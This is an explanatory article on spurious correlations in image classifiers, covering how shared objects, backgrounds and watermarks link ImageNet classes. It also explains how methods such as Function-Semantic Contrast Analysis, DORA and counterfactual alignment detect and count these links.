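# Spurious correlations in image classification: co-occurring objects, shared backgrounds and unnatural factors

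## How two classes in an image classifier come to depend on each other

In image classification, a spurious correlation is an association in the training data between a label and a feature of the picture that is not part of the labeled object, such as snow, a watermark or a bystander. A classifier trained on such data often relies on that feature. Two classes with no obvious connection can then become linked inside the classifier because both depend on the same feature.

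An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list. Most are neural networks, which developers fit to a training set, a large collection of pictures labeled with the right class. The network computes a number called a logit for every class and returns the class with the largest logit. A classifier with 1,000 classes therefore contains 1,000 functions from pictures to numbers. Each function is a class representation, and one can compare two of them by checking whether their values rise and fall on the same pictures.

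Much of the evidence on spurious correlations comes from ImageNet, especially the part used for a yearly competition. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how the organisers collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had people label them by hand with one of 1,000 object categories. Each photograph has only one label, but many show more than one kind of object. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-examined the validation images, which researchers use to measure accuracy, and found that 33.3% show objects from several of the 1,000 classes. They also found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong and that 3.8% of the images contain no object from any class. One picture labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a sweatshirt.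 The label typically comes from the search query that retrieved the picture, which need not match the most prominent object in it.

### A correlation in the data

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduces Waterbirds, a dataset for studying a spurious correlation under controlled conditions. Each image shows a bird cut out of one collection of photographs and pasted onto a scene from another, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on either background.

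The bird's shape and plumage are the core features, meaning the features of the object that the classifier should use. The background is a spurious factor because it predicts the label in the training data but is not a core feature. The 95% match between background and label is the spurious correlation, and it exists in the images before anyone trains a model on them.

A model may or may not learn to use the background. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, uses the word "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Sagawa and colleagues' standard network, a ResNet-50, relied heavily on the background. It classified every training picture correctly, and its average test accuracy, weighted to match the training mix, was 97.3%. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, its accuracy was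 60.0%. Researchers call this worst-group accuracy, and a large gap between it and the average is the usual sign of a shortcut.

Average accuracy hides the failure because the exceptions are rare. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) use Waterbirds, still a standard benchmark, to show how uneven the errors can be in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*. Suppose a model's answer follows the background in 98% of pictures. Out of 1,000 pictures with the training mix, it gets 49 of the 50 mismatched ones wrong and 19 of the 950 matched ones. It is right about 93% of the time, but 72% of its errors are on the 5% of pictures that are mismatched.

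### A dependence in the model

Waterbirds has only two classes, and the background raises one logit while lowering the other. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, a factor can also raise or lower two logits together. In *Finding Spurious Correlations with Function-Semantic Contrast Analysis*, Bykov, Kopf and Höhne (2023) found that the logits for "diaper" and "rocking chair" behave this way in DenseNet-161, a widely used ImageNet network. The pair had a contrast score of 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a high score means that two logits respond alike although their class names differ widely in meaning.

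A diaper and a rocking chair look nothing alike, so Bykov and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training photographs. Pictures of diapers naturally contain small children. The "rocking chair" pictures also contain many children, sitting in the chairs without diapers. ImageNet has no class for children and hardly any for people. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) counts three (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), although 17% of the images contain at least one face. The classifier therefore can't label a picture "child", and a child in a picture can only count as evidence for some other class.

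The photographs alone do not prove that the network uses the child, so Bykov and colleagues pasted a child onto a picture of a chair and compared the network's predictions before and after. The prediction shifted towards "rocking chair". Since they had added only the child, this is good evidence that the child counts in favour of that class. However, they demonstrated this on one picture rather than measuring it over many chairs, and they tested only the "rocking chair" class. For "diaper", the evidence is that the pictures with the highest logits show children. The network also tied "diaper" to "crib", "cradle", "hamper", "band-aid", "bath towel" and other classes, so "rocking chair" looks like one member of a cluster.

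An unintended dependence is a correlation between the behaviour of two class representations, caused by a spurious factor that they share. It is easy to confuse with correlation in the data, which one can find without a model, for example by counting the children in ImageNet's rocking-chair photographs. Finding the link between the two classes' logits requires running the model.

### From the correlation to the dependence

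The dependence begins when the same factor appears in pictures of both classes. Small children wear diapers everywhere, so *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* would call their correlation with diapers world-induced. The cause is less clear for rocking chairs. Most rocking chairs probably stand empty or hold adults, and the number of children in ImageNet's pictures of them may depend more on which photographs people upload to Flickr than on how often children sit in rocking chairs. The survey calls a correlation sampling-induced if it comes from the way people collected the data.

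The standard training procedure, empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the network to reduce its average error on the training pictures. Each label gives the correct class but doesn't indicate which part of the picture makes it correct. According to the review of earlier work in *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), a network trained this way will learn shortcut features as long as they help. A person in the picture helps narrow down the class. Yang and colleagues found faces in 58.90% of the pictures in ImageNet's clothing classes and in 1.69% of those in its bird classes. A child in the picture doesn't help distinguish diapers from rocking chairs, but it makes both far more likely than any of the 59 kinds of bird.

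The link itself forms in the last layer. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write the logit of class $k$ for a picture $x$ as

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{j} w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k .$$

The numbers $\phi_j(x)$ are features that the rest of the network has computed from the picture, 2,048 of them in the ResNet-50 that Neuhaus and colleagues examined. All 1,000 classes draw on the same features. Only the weights $w_{kj}$ and the constant $b_k$ belong to class $k$. Now suppose that feature $j$ responds to children, and that training has given it a positive weight for both "diaper" and "rocking chair". A picture with a child raises $\phi_j$, and both logits go up. Over many pictures, this one feature contributes

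$$w_{kj}\,w_{lj}\,\mathrm{Var}(\phi_j)$$

to the covariance of the logits of classes $k$ and $l$, which is positive whenever the two weights have the same sign. (A real network will usually spread "child" over many features, but the sum works in the same way.)

*WASP* (2024) provides some direct evidence that the weights move like this. It examined classifiers built on foundation models such as CLIP, which places images and text in a common space, so one can compare a class's weights with words. During training, the weights drifted away from the class name and towards spurious attributes.

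When two classes share a factor, the effect depends on which class has the factor in more of its training pictures. Neuhaus and colleagues give the example of "fireboat" and "fountain". Both classes have training pictures with jets of water, but fireboats have more of them. The networks they examined associated the jet with "fireboat" and misclassified many fountains with a water jet as fireboats.

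### Why a correlation need not become a shortcut

Different training can reduce this dependence, as results on Waterbirds show. Sagawa and colleagues also trained the network to minimise the error of the worst group instead of the average error, with stronger regularisation (here, a penalty on large weights or an early end to training, either of which keeps the network from fitting the training set perfectly). In their tuned comparison, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 91.4%. Drawing the four groups equally often during training gave 88.0%. The training set, with its 95% correlation, was the same in every case. However, both methods require a record of the background in every training picture.

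Accuracy on the worst group also depends on the length of training. After one pass through the data, the ordinary network got only 6.7% of that group right, so it was classifying backgrounds more than birds. After 300 passes it reached the 60.0% given above. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, derive a similar order of learning for a small two-layer network. In their setting, the true label depends on whether two inputs differ, and a third input agrees with the label in most examples. They prove that the network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. If the correlation is so strong that there are almost no exceptions, where the third input disagrees with the label, accuracy on those exceptions falls towards zero. If a constant share of exceptions remains, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually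 learns the true rule but also keeps the spurious one.

How much a network relies on a factor depends on how reliably the factor predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these predictivity and availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. In one experiment, they drew pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label 90% of the time, and the network favoured the larger shape. When the circle covered four times the area of the square, the network favoured it even when its colour was the less reliable guide. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this is why networks so often rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of the frame than the object. By the same logic, a factor that is hard to extract may correlate well with a label and do little harm.

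Nobody can yet look at a dataset and list the correlations a network will learn from it. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) calls this an open question and finds that shortcut learning involves the whole network. Shallow layers mostly encode the spurious feature, while deep layers mostly lose the core one. This seems slightly at odds with *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), where retraining only the final weights made an ImageNet network less reliant on backgrounds, with minimal loss of accuracy on the original pictures. Both can be true if the core features weaken without disappearing, because new final weights can then still recover much of the core information.

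### Three sources

Researchers commonly sort unintended dependences by the kind of factor the two classes share. A co-occurring object is a separate thing that often appears in pictures of a class, like the bird feeder in ImageNet's pictures of hummingbirds. A shared background is a scene or surface, such as snow or water, that appears in pictures of several classes. An unnatural factor, or artifact, is a mark with no meaningful link to the class, such as a watermark or a photographer's tag.

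Sorting spurious correlations by source is useful because each source needs its own test and repair. For an object, one can look for photographs that show it without the class. Neuhaus and colleagues did this for 100 spurious features and measured how often a network gave a real picture of the class a higher score than a picture of the spurious feature alone. One network trained only on the 1,000 classes reached 0.850, where 1 is perfect. A version first trained on a much larger set of ImageNet classes, in which the bird feeder has its own class, reached 0.917. Giving the object its own label therefore seems to help, although the larger set also contains many more pictures, which may explain part of the gain.

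A shared background is harder to fix with extra labels, since every photograph has a background. The natural test is to move the object to a different scene, as in Waterbirds, and the usual repair is to balance or reweight the combinations of object and background. To test for reliance on a watermark, one can add it to pictures of other classes and see whether the predictions change. One repair is to delete the watermark from the training pictures. Bykov and colleagues also mention adding it to all of them, so that it no longer predicts any class.

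## How one study found and counted the three sources

A classifier with 1,000 classes has 499,500 pairs of classes, too many to inspect by hand. To find the pairs most likely to share a spurious factor, Bykov, Kopf and Höhne developed Function-Semantic Contrast Analysis, which compares two distances for every pair. The functional distance is small if the logits for the two classes respond to the same pictures, and the semantic distance is small if the class names have related meanings. Two breeds of dog should be close on both measures. If two classes are functionally close but have unrelated names, a person looks at their pictures to find out why.

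### Functional distance

To measure how alike two logits behave, Bykov, Kopf and Höhne looked at the pictures on which each logit is highest, which they call activation-maximisation signals. They used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and standardised each logit, so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over these images. They then divided the images into ten blocks of 5,000. For each class $i$, they kept the picture with the highest logit in each block $D_t$:

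$$s^i_t = \arg\max_{x \in D_t} f_i(x), \qquad t = 1, \dots, 10 .$$

Every class therefore has ten top pictures. Relying on only one would be risky, because it may belong to a different class. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022), which introduced this procedure, found that the picture with the highest "Siberian husky" logit in one network belongs to the class "dogsled".

The next step is to see how each logit responds to the other class's top pictures. Let $\mu^i_j$ be the mean of logit $j$ over the ten top pictures of class $i$. Each set of top pictures then gives a vector with two coordinates, the mean of logit $i$ and the mean of logit $j$:

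$$r_{ij} = \begin{pmatrix} \mu^i_i \\ \mu^i_j \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r_{ji} = \begin{pmatrix} \mu^j_i \\ \mu^j_j \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Extreme-Activation distance depends only on the angle between these vectors:

$$d_F(i,j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1 - \cos(r_{ij}, r_{ji})} .$$

This equals the sine of half the angle, so it runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose that the top pictures of class $i$ give the means (10, 6) and those of class $j$ give (5, 9). The cosine is

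$$\frac{10 \cdot 5 + 6 \cdot 9}{\sqrt{136}\,\sqrt{106}} \approx 0.866,$$

which corresponds to an angle of 30° and a distance of about 0.26. Each logit is well above its average on the other class's pictures. If each logit stayed at its average there, the vectors would be (10, 0) and (0, 9). They would be at right angles, and the distance would be about 0.71. A distance above 0.71 means that at least one logit falls below its average on the other class's top pictures.

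The Extreme-Activation distance uses at most 20 images per pair, few enough for a person to look through for a common feature. This is its advantage over an ordinary correlation between the two logits, which one could compute over all 50,000 images.

### Semantic distance

For the class names, the method uses WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and arranges nouns in a hierarchy from "entity" down to specific things. ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, so each of them already has a place in the hierarchy. The Wu-Palmer distance between two classes is

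$$d_C(i,j) = 1 - \frac{2\,\ell(a)}{\ell(w_i) + \ell(w_j)},$$

where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the WordNet entries for the two classes, $a$ is their most specific common ancestor, and $\ell$ is the number of steps from the top of the hierarchy.

Some of the paths appear in *Semantic Depth Matters* by Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025). "Garbage truck" is 11 steps below "entity" and "coral reef" is 7. Their paths separate after "object", 2 steps down, so the distance between them is 1 − 4/18, or about 0.78. "Fire engine" is also 11 steps down, and its path matches that of "garbage truck" as far as "truck", 10 steps down, so the distance between those two is 1 − 20/22, or about 0.09.

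WordNet's hierarchy classifies things by kind and contains no information about where people photograph them. This is useful because a semantic distance that already reflected spurious correlations would hide them. For example, a distance based on how often words occur together in text would probably place "diaper" near "crib". However, Bykov, Kopf and Höhne acknowledge that the hierarchy is only a rough guide to appearance. Things of different kinds can look alike, and the method flags those pairs as suspicious too.

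### Contrast score

The two distances have different scales, so the method converts each into a percentile, the share of pairs whose distance is no larger. (The paper's formula has an inverse cumulative distribution function at this point, but its text describes the percentile.) If $P_C$ and $P_F$ are the semantic and functional percentiles, the contrast score is

$$\mathrm{fsc}(i,j) = P_C(i,j) - P_F(i,j) .$$

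If a pair is among the functionally closest 1%, but its names are further apart than those of 80% of pairs, it scores 0.80 − 0.01 = 0.79. Two similar breeds of dog score close to 0, because both percentiles are small. The score is negative when the names are related but the logits behave differently.

The search covered only the functionally closest 1% of pairs, so "diaper" and "rocking chair", with a score of 0.35, must have a semantic percentile of 0.35 or 0.36. Nearly two thirds of all class pairs have names semantically further apart. The score is high only compared with those of other functionally close pairs, which tend to be related classes.

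The search includes only the closest 1% of pairs by Extreme-Activation distance. Their functional percentiles differ by at most 0.01, so ranking them by contrast is almost the same as ranking them by semantic distance in WordNet.

### A check against known watermark classes

Bykov, Kopf and Höhne tested the method on a known dependence. Some ImageNet pictures have Chinese watermarks, and several logits respond to them. They identified the affected classes by following the procedure in *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023), which added random strings of Chinese characters to copies of 998 ImageNet pictures. For each logit, they computed the AUROC, which is the probability that the logit is higher for a random watermarked picture than for a random clean one. A logit that ignores watermarks has an AUROC of about 0.5.

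At a cut-off of 0.9, GoogLeNet had 21 watermark classes and DenseNet-161 had 22. Every pair of watermark classes should share a dependence, and in both networks these pairs had statistically significantly higher contrast scores than other pairs. The authors then ranked all the pairs and counted how many watermark pairs came near the top.

| | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark classes | 21 | 22 |
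| Pairs of watermark classes | 210 | 231 |
| Found in the top 1,000 | 8 | 0 |
| Found in the top 5,000 | 38 | 32 |
| Found in the top 10,000 | 52 | 42 |

Bykov, Kopf and Höhne conclude that examining 2% of all pairs, or about 10,000, can recover 25% of the known watermark pairs in GoogLeNet and 18% in DenseNet-161. However, they ranked only the functionally closest 2.5% of pairs, or about 12,490. The top 10,000 make up 80% of that pool, so even a random order would have put most of the pool's watermark pairs among them.

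Most of the recovery comes from functional closeness. A random 2.5% of all pairs would contain about five of GoogLeNet's 210 watermark pairs, and the pool contained at least 52. The contribution of the contrast ranking is smaller and less consistent. If the 52 pairs were in random order within the pool, about 4 would be in the top 1,000 and 21 in the top 5,000, compared with the actual 8 and 38. For DenseNet-161, the corresponding numbers are 3 and 17, compared with 0 and 32. (If the last 2,490 pairs in the pool contain more watermark pairs, the ranking added less than this.)

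DenseNet-161 had no watermark pairs in the top 1,000, probably because of the distances between class names in WordNet. Watermark classes such as "carton", "broom" and "apron" are all manufactured objects, so their names are only moderately far apart. Pairs such as "snow leopard" and "crossword puzzle", which share a black-and-white pattern, have more distant names and can rank above watermark pairs.

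The check also missed at least three quarters of the known pairs, which were either outside the pool or at its lower end. One possible cause is that the check relied on top pictures, since a logit may respond to watermarks without being highest on a watermarked picture. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) demonstrated this kind of failure in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*. They trained a small network on images of squares, ovals and hearts in which the squares tended to be on the left. The six images with the highest "square" logit were all large squares and showed no preference for the left. Among six random images with a logit near zero, three showed other shapes on the left. Such a small sample only illustrates how a spurious factor can matter most where the core feature is absent.

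The list of watermark classes is uncertain. Bykov, Müller and Höhne counted up to 285 sensitive classes in GoogLeNet, using a measure that also includes logits that fall when a watermark appears. The pairs that the check treated as unaffected probably include many weaker cases. The authors also could not know which of those pairs share some other spurious factor, so the check cannot provide a false-alarm rate.

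### Sorting 1,000 pairs

Bykov, Kopf and Höhne used DenseNet-161 for the count. They restricted the search to the functionally closest 1% of pairs, about 5,000, and examined the 1,000 with the highest contrast scores. For each pair, they compared the two sets of top pictures and recorded what the pictures had in common.

| What the two classes shared | Pairs out of 1,000 | Share of the unintended pairs |
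|---|---|---|
| Co-occurring objects | 320 (32%) | 68% |
| A background | 123 (12.3%) | 26% |
| An unnatural factor | 26 (2.6%) | 6% |
| Something else, mostly a natural resemblance | 531 (53.1%) | |

The natural resemblances include "geyser" and "volcano", which both produce plumes of smoke or steam. The study doesn't classify these resemblances as spurious, because the plumes are characteristic of both classes.

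The percentages are shares of high-contrast pairs from the closest 1% in one network, not shares of the network's errors or of all the spurious correlations in ImageNet. A factor may cause many mistakes in a single class but produce no pairs, and a harmless factor may produce dozens.

The selection also favours some kinds of factor over others. Two related animals that share a habitat have a low contrast score because their names are close, so the ranking tends to leave them out. Shared backgrounds may therefore be more common than 12.3% suggests. The figure for unnatural factors may also be too low, since the watermark pairs ranked poorly in the earlier check.

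Counting pairs gives extra weight to factors that many classes share, because a factor common to $m$ classes can produce $m(m-1)/2$ pairs. The paper names six classes linked by watermarks in this search ("safe", "scale", "apron", "backpack", "carton" and "swab"), which could account for 15 of the 26 pairs with an unnatural factor.

Pairs in the largest category can have a small functional distance even if the network has learned no shortcut. Cups and coffeepots, for example, often appear in the same picture. Even if one logit responded only to cups and the other only to coffeepots, both would be high on a picture that shows both objects. Since many ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, some of the 320 pairs may reflect what is in the pictures more than what the network has learned. The category also includes mislabelled pictures, such as tigers labelled "tiger cat".

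The sorting took about three hours, or 11 seconds per pair. That is little time for an audit of a large network, and it revealed the unexpected link between children and rocking chairs. But 11 seconds allows only a quick judgement from the pictures, with no experiment to confirm the cause, and the authors warn that a single factor rarely explains a pair. The order of the three categories is therefore more reliable than their exact figures.

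### A comparison of 78 models

Bykov, Kopf and Höhne also asked whether more accurate networks have fewer associations between classes. They took 78 ImageNet classifiers from Torchvision, a public software library, and computed the matrix $F$ of functional distances between all classes for each one. They compared it with an ideal matrix $Q$, in which every class is at distance 0 from itself and $1/\sqrt{2}$ from every other class, as if all logits ignored each other's top pictures. The measure of association is the Frobenius norm

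$$\lVert F - Q \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (F_{ij} - Q_{ij})^2} .$$

Networks with higher top-5 accuracy (the share of pictures whose correct class is among the five largest logits) had lower norms. This does not show that better networks have fewer unintended dependences, because the norm does not use the class names. The resemblance between a husky and a malamute contributes to the norm in the same way as a shared watermark. Pairs in which one logit falls on the other's pictures also contribute. Separating similar dog breeds more sharply could lower a network's norm, and would also make the network more accurate.

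### DORA: looking for outliers

The Extreme-Activation distance was introduced as part of DORA (Data-Agnostic Representation Analysis), which Bykov, Deb and colleagues designed mainly for the features inside a network. Unlike logits, these features have no names, so their distances can't be compared with semantic distances. DORA looks for outliers instead, assuming that a feature that detects something foreign to the task, such as a watermark, will be far from most other features.

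DORA can also work without a dataset. It replaces the top pictures with synthetic images, each made by starting from random noise and adjusting it to make the feature's value as high as possible. This helps when the training data are secret, because pictures from another dataset can mislead. For instance, one feature in CLIP responds to *Star Wars*, but the feature's top ImageNet pictures don't reveal this because ImageNet contains no pictures from the films.

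In a controlled test, Bykov, Deb and colleagues trained a network on 200 classes of ordinary photographs and 10 classes of handwritten digits. They then tried to identify the digit classes by applying five outlier-detection methods to the distances alone. With the two-coordinate distance described above, the average AUROC was 0.90 for real pictures and 0.89 for synthetic ones, compared with 0.80 for a distance based on ordinary correlation. But digits on a black background are much more unusual than most spurious factors in photographs.

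The authors also applied DORA to networks trained on ImageNet. One outlier feature in a ResNet18 separated pictures with Chinese watermarks from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.94, and its nearest neighbours also responded to watermarks. In a DenseNet-121, one feature detected Latin text with an AUROC of 0.84. After the authors retrained the whole network on chest X-rays, the feature's AUROC was still 0.81, so a dependence learned from one dataset can survive in a network adapted to another.

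They also compared each distance between logits with distances between class names, using three WordNet measures and one based on word use in text. Across eight ImageNet networks, the average correlation with the class-name distances was 0.45 for the two-coordinate distance, 0.43 for a distance based on ordinary correlation, and 0.50 for a version that uses the responses of all 1,000 logits. By this standard, the two-coordinate distance used in Function-Semantic Contrast Analysis is barely better than ordinary correlation, and its main benefit is that people can inspect the pictures behind it. High correlation with WordNet is also an odd goal for this method because it looks for disagreements with WordNet.

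DORA's central assumption, that spurious features are unusual, fails when a spurious factor affects many features. Function-Semantic Contrast Analysis avoids this problem by using the class names, but it works only when each representation has a known meaning.

### Counterfactual alignment: changing the image

Both methods observe how representations respond to the same images, without altering an image to see which part of it matters. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) changes an image until one classifier's prediction falls, then checks whether a second classifier's prediction changes too. If it does, the two classifiers probably use some of the same features.

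To keep the altered image realistic, they use an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a list of numbers $z$ and reconstructs an image $D(z)$ from it. Starting from the original code $z_0$, they move in the direction that lowers the prediction of the first classifier, $f_b$:

$$z_\lambda = z_0 - \lambda\,\frac{\partial f_b(D(z_0))}{\partial z} .$$

They increase $\lambda$ until the prediction has fallen by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, or until it starts to rise again. The effect on the second classifier, $f_1$, is the relative change

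$$\frac{\Delta f_1}{\Delta f_b},$$

where $\Delta$ stands for a classifier's prediction on the altered image $D(z_\lambda)$ minus its prediction on the unaltered reconstruction $D(z_0)$.

If the first prediction falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the second from 0.8 to 0.5, the relative change is 0.5. A value near 0 means the second classifier's prediction barely changed, and a negative value means it rose.

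Cohen and colleagues mostly tested the method on classifiers for 40 attributes of celebrities' faces. "Male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in both the labels and the predictions, but the relative change between them was low. For "pointy nose" and "smiling", the correlation was weak and the relative change was high. Two predictions can therefore be correlated without being based on the same feature, which is the difficulty with cups and coffeepots.

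To check that the method detects a known dependence, the researchers added 0.3 times the output of the "arched eyebrows" classifier to that of the "smiling" classifier. On an example image, the relative change between "smiling" and "arched eyebrows" rose from 0.01 to 0.97, and the altered image now showed different eyebrows. The result is clear, but they built the dependence directly into the formula, which makes it easier to find than one a network learned from data.

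They also tried the method on Waterbirds. They trained separate classifiers to recognise water and land backgrounds, then altered images to lower the "waterbird" prediction. For an ordinarily trained network, the relative change was 0.35 with the water classifier and −0.36 with the land classifier. Training for the worst group reduced these to 0.25 and −0.22, and raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.92 on pictures chosen so that bird and background disagreed. A third network, trained with extra weight on pictures misclassified after a first round of training, had a larger relative change (0.42 and −0.43) and a lower AUROC (0.65). Across the three networks, a smaller relative change went with a higher AUROC. However, the relative change was still far from zero in the best network, and the researchers note that their autoencoder had difficulty altering the birds.

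The approach is limited by the quality of the autoencoder, since it will miss any factor that the autoencoder can't change. Cohen and colleagues also warn about what they call spurious alignment. Suppose that a cow classifier and a chicken classifier both lower their predictions when they detect a beach. Changing the background then affects both, and someone might conclude that they share a feature of the animals. Such cases can mislead a researcher who wants to know what a cow classifier has learned about cows, but they are useful to one who is looking for unintended dependences.

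### Methods from 2025 and 2026

The recent method closest to Function-Semantic Contrast Analysis needs no images to find suspicious pairs. Filus and colleagues calculate the cosine similarity between the final-layer weights of two classes. They connect the most similar classes in a graph and look up the most specific common ancestor of each connected pair in WordNet. If that ancestor is very general, they flag the pair as suspicious. In a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, the method linked "coral reef" with "rock beauty", a fish that lives on reefs. In another network, it linked "robin" with "stage". They suggest that both classes have pictures with sky in the background, and that some musical instruments look like branches, but they did not test either explanation.

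Comparing the weights of two classes is fast, but it can miss a dependence between their logits. The covariance of the logits is $w_k^{\top} \Sigma\, w_l$, where $w_k$ and $w_l$ are the weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. The cosine between the weights ignores $\Sigma$. If one class relies on a feature for snow and the other on a feature for bright white surfaces, the cosine may be low even though both logits rise on the same pictures.

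The result also depends on the stage of training. Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, tracked these weights in six networks over 400 passes through the training data. The similarity between each class and its nearest neighbours rose quickly at first, then declined after peaking at about 15 passes in convolutional networks and about 40 in vision transformers, a newer design. A network whose training stopped early could therefore appear to have stronger links between classes than the same network after full training.

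Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, compared individual images instead of whole classes. They used UrbanCars, an artificial dataset in which both the background and a second object are correlated with the type of car. Both factors are labelled, so they could check what similar images had in common. Of all pairs of training images from different classes, 18.1% shared the background, the object or both. Among the 986 pairs that CLIP placed closest together, 94.8% did. This is much stronger evidence than the watermark check that unexpected closeness across classes indicates a shared spurious factor. However, UrbanCars has strong correlations by design and contains only cars. In ImageNet, where the classes are far more varied, about half of the high-contrast pairs could be explained without a spurious factor.

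Some newer methods audit one class at a time. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes an audit in which a person lists valid and spurious concepts for a class and compares the network's internal features with the list. Of 26 ImageNet classes, none relied entirely on features that matched valid concepts. *UNBOX* (2026) describes in words what raises each class's output, without access to the network's internals. For "space bar", it describes someone typing, whether or not the key is visible. One could search these descriptions for cues that several classes share, although neither method starts from pairs.

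Other researchers identify the features that two classes have in common. *FaCT* (2025) presents networks in which one shared set of concepts explains the predictions for every class. When such a network confused basketball with volleyball, the concepts that contributed to the logits of both classes included the ball, the jerseys and the players' limbs. An older method, which finds separate concepts for each class, produced similar concepts for the two classes but did not link them.

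*SALVE* (2025) changes the strength of a shared feature inside the network. One feature responded to tower-like shapes in pictures of both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but had little effect on churches, which the network could probably still recognise from steeples and stained glass. A contrast score is the same in both directions, so it could not have revealed this difference. Accuracy on chain saws also rose slightly when the tower feature was weakened and fell slightly when it was strengthened, a link that the top pictures gave no reason to expect.

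## When a shared feature counts as unintended

Natural resemblance explained most of the 531 DenseNet-161 pairs outside the three categories. How one distinguishes natural resemblance from unintended dependence affects every percentage in the count.

### Smoke, text and patterns

In this network, smoke or steam links "geyser", "steam locomotive", "volcano" and "cannon". Text links "menu", "website", "envelope", "book jacket" and "packet", and a black-and-white pattern links "snow leopard" with "crossword puzzle". For each class, one can ask whether the feature belongs to the object.

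*SpurLens* (2025) presents a method for finding spurious cues in models that handle both images and text. The method uses GPT-4, a language model, to list things that often appear in pictures of a class. GPT-4 then checks each thing against three conditions: it can exist without the object, it is not part of the object, and it does not always or almost always appear with the object. Only things that meet all three stay on the list of possible spurious cues.

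A snow leopard's markings are part of the animal, and the grid is part of the crossword, so neither would stay on the list. The two classes seem to share a feature too coarse to separate spots from squares. Text is part of nearly every menu and website, but envelopes and packets don't need it. A network that responds to any text may also respond to a caption added to the photograph, even though the caption is part of neither object.

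Smoke is the most doubtful case. It would stay on the list for "cannon" because it can exist without a cannon, is not part of one, and usually comes from something else. A cannon smokes only briefly after firing, and many cannons on display never fire. A geyser's eruptions of water and steam, however, distinguish it from other hot springs. The same feature can therefore be characteristic of one class and incidental to another, and this difference is lost when the pair is judged as a whole. Three of the six pairs formed by the four smoke classes include "cannon", and someone stricter about smoke could classify those three as unintended.

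### Causes

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. It may be due to chance or to a third variable that influences both. Bell and Wang (2026) start from this definition in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and describe a common test for causation, which is to change one variable and see whether the other changes.

The definition works well for a network that was trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals and relied on a metal token that technicians place on the patient. Both the token's position and the share of patients with pneumonia differed between hospitals, but moving the token would not change whether a patient has pneumonia.

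However, a non-causal correlation can still be dependable. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Lighting up the night would not change the tides, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense. But it reflects a stable natural pattern, and a model that predicted the tides from moonlight might do reasonably well.

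*Probing the Probes* (2025) gives a stricter definition for single features, under which a feature is spuriously correlated with a concept if it predicts the concept but is not causally necessary for it. Smoke is spurious for "cannon" by this standard, which seems right. But a snow leopard's markings would also be spurious, because a snow leopard with an unusual coat would still be a snow leopard, and few other visible features would be strictly necessary for a concept.

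### Correlation with a single feature

A purely statistical definition avoids the question of causes. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose one for tasks that require understanding language. If there are two equally likely labels, every single feature $x_i$ should leave them equally likely:

$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 .$$

Any departure from this is spurious. For example, the word "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones. A competent reader knows that it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so judges the whole sentence.

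Such departures easily arise during data collection. Suppose that "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative examples, but the person collecting them rejects a share $r$ of the negative ones that contain it. The share of positive examples among those with "amazing" is then

$$\frac{1}{2 - r},$$

which is two thirds when $r$ is one half. Collecting more examples in the same way doesn't remove the bias. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in a dataset of sentence pairs and found a very large number that were correlated with a label. They included words as ordinary as "for" and "to".

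The argument does not apply well to photographs. The next word can reverse the meaning of "amazing", but little in a picture could make a snow leopard's coat evidence that the animal is not a snow leopard. The coat would still be spurious under this definition, just because it predicts the label. Gardner and colleagues limit their claim to language and accept that using "amazing" helps if the only goal is to classify reviews accurately.

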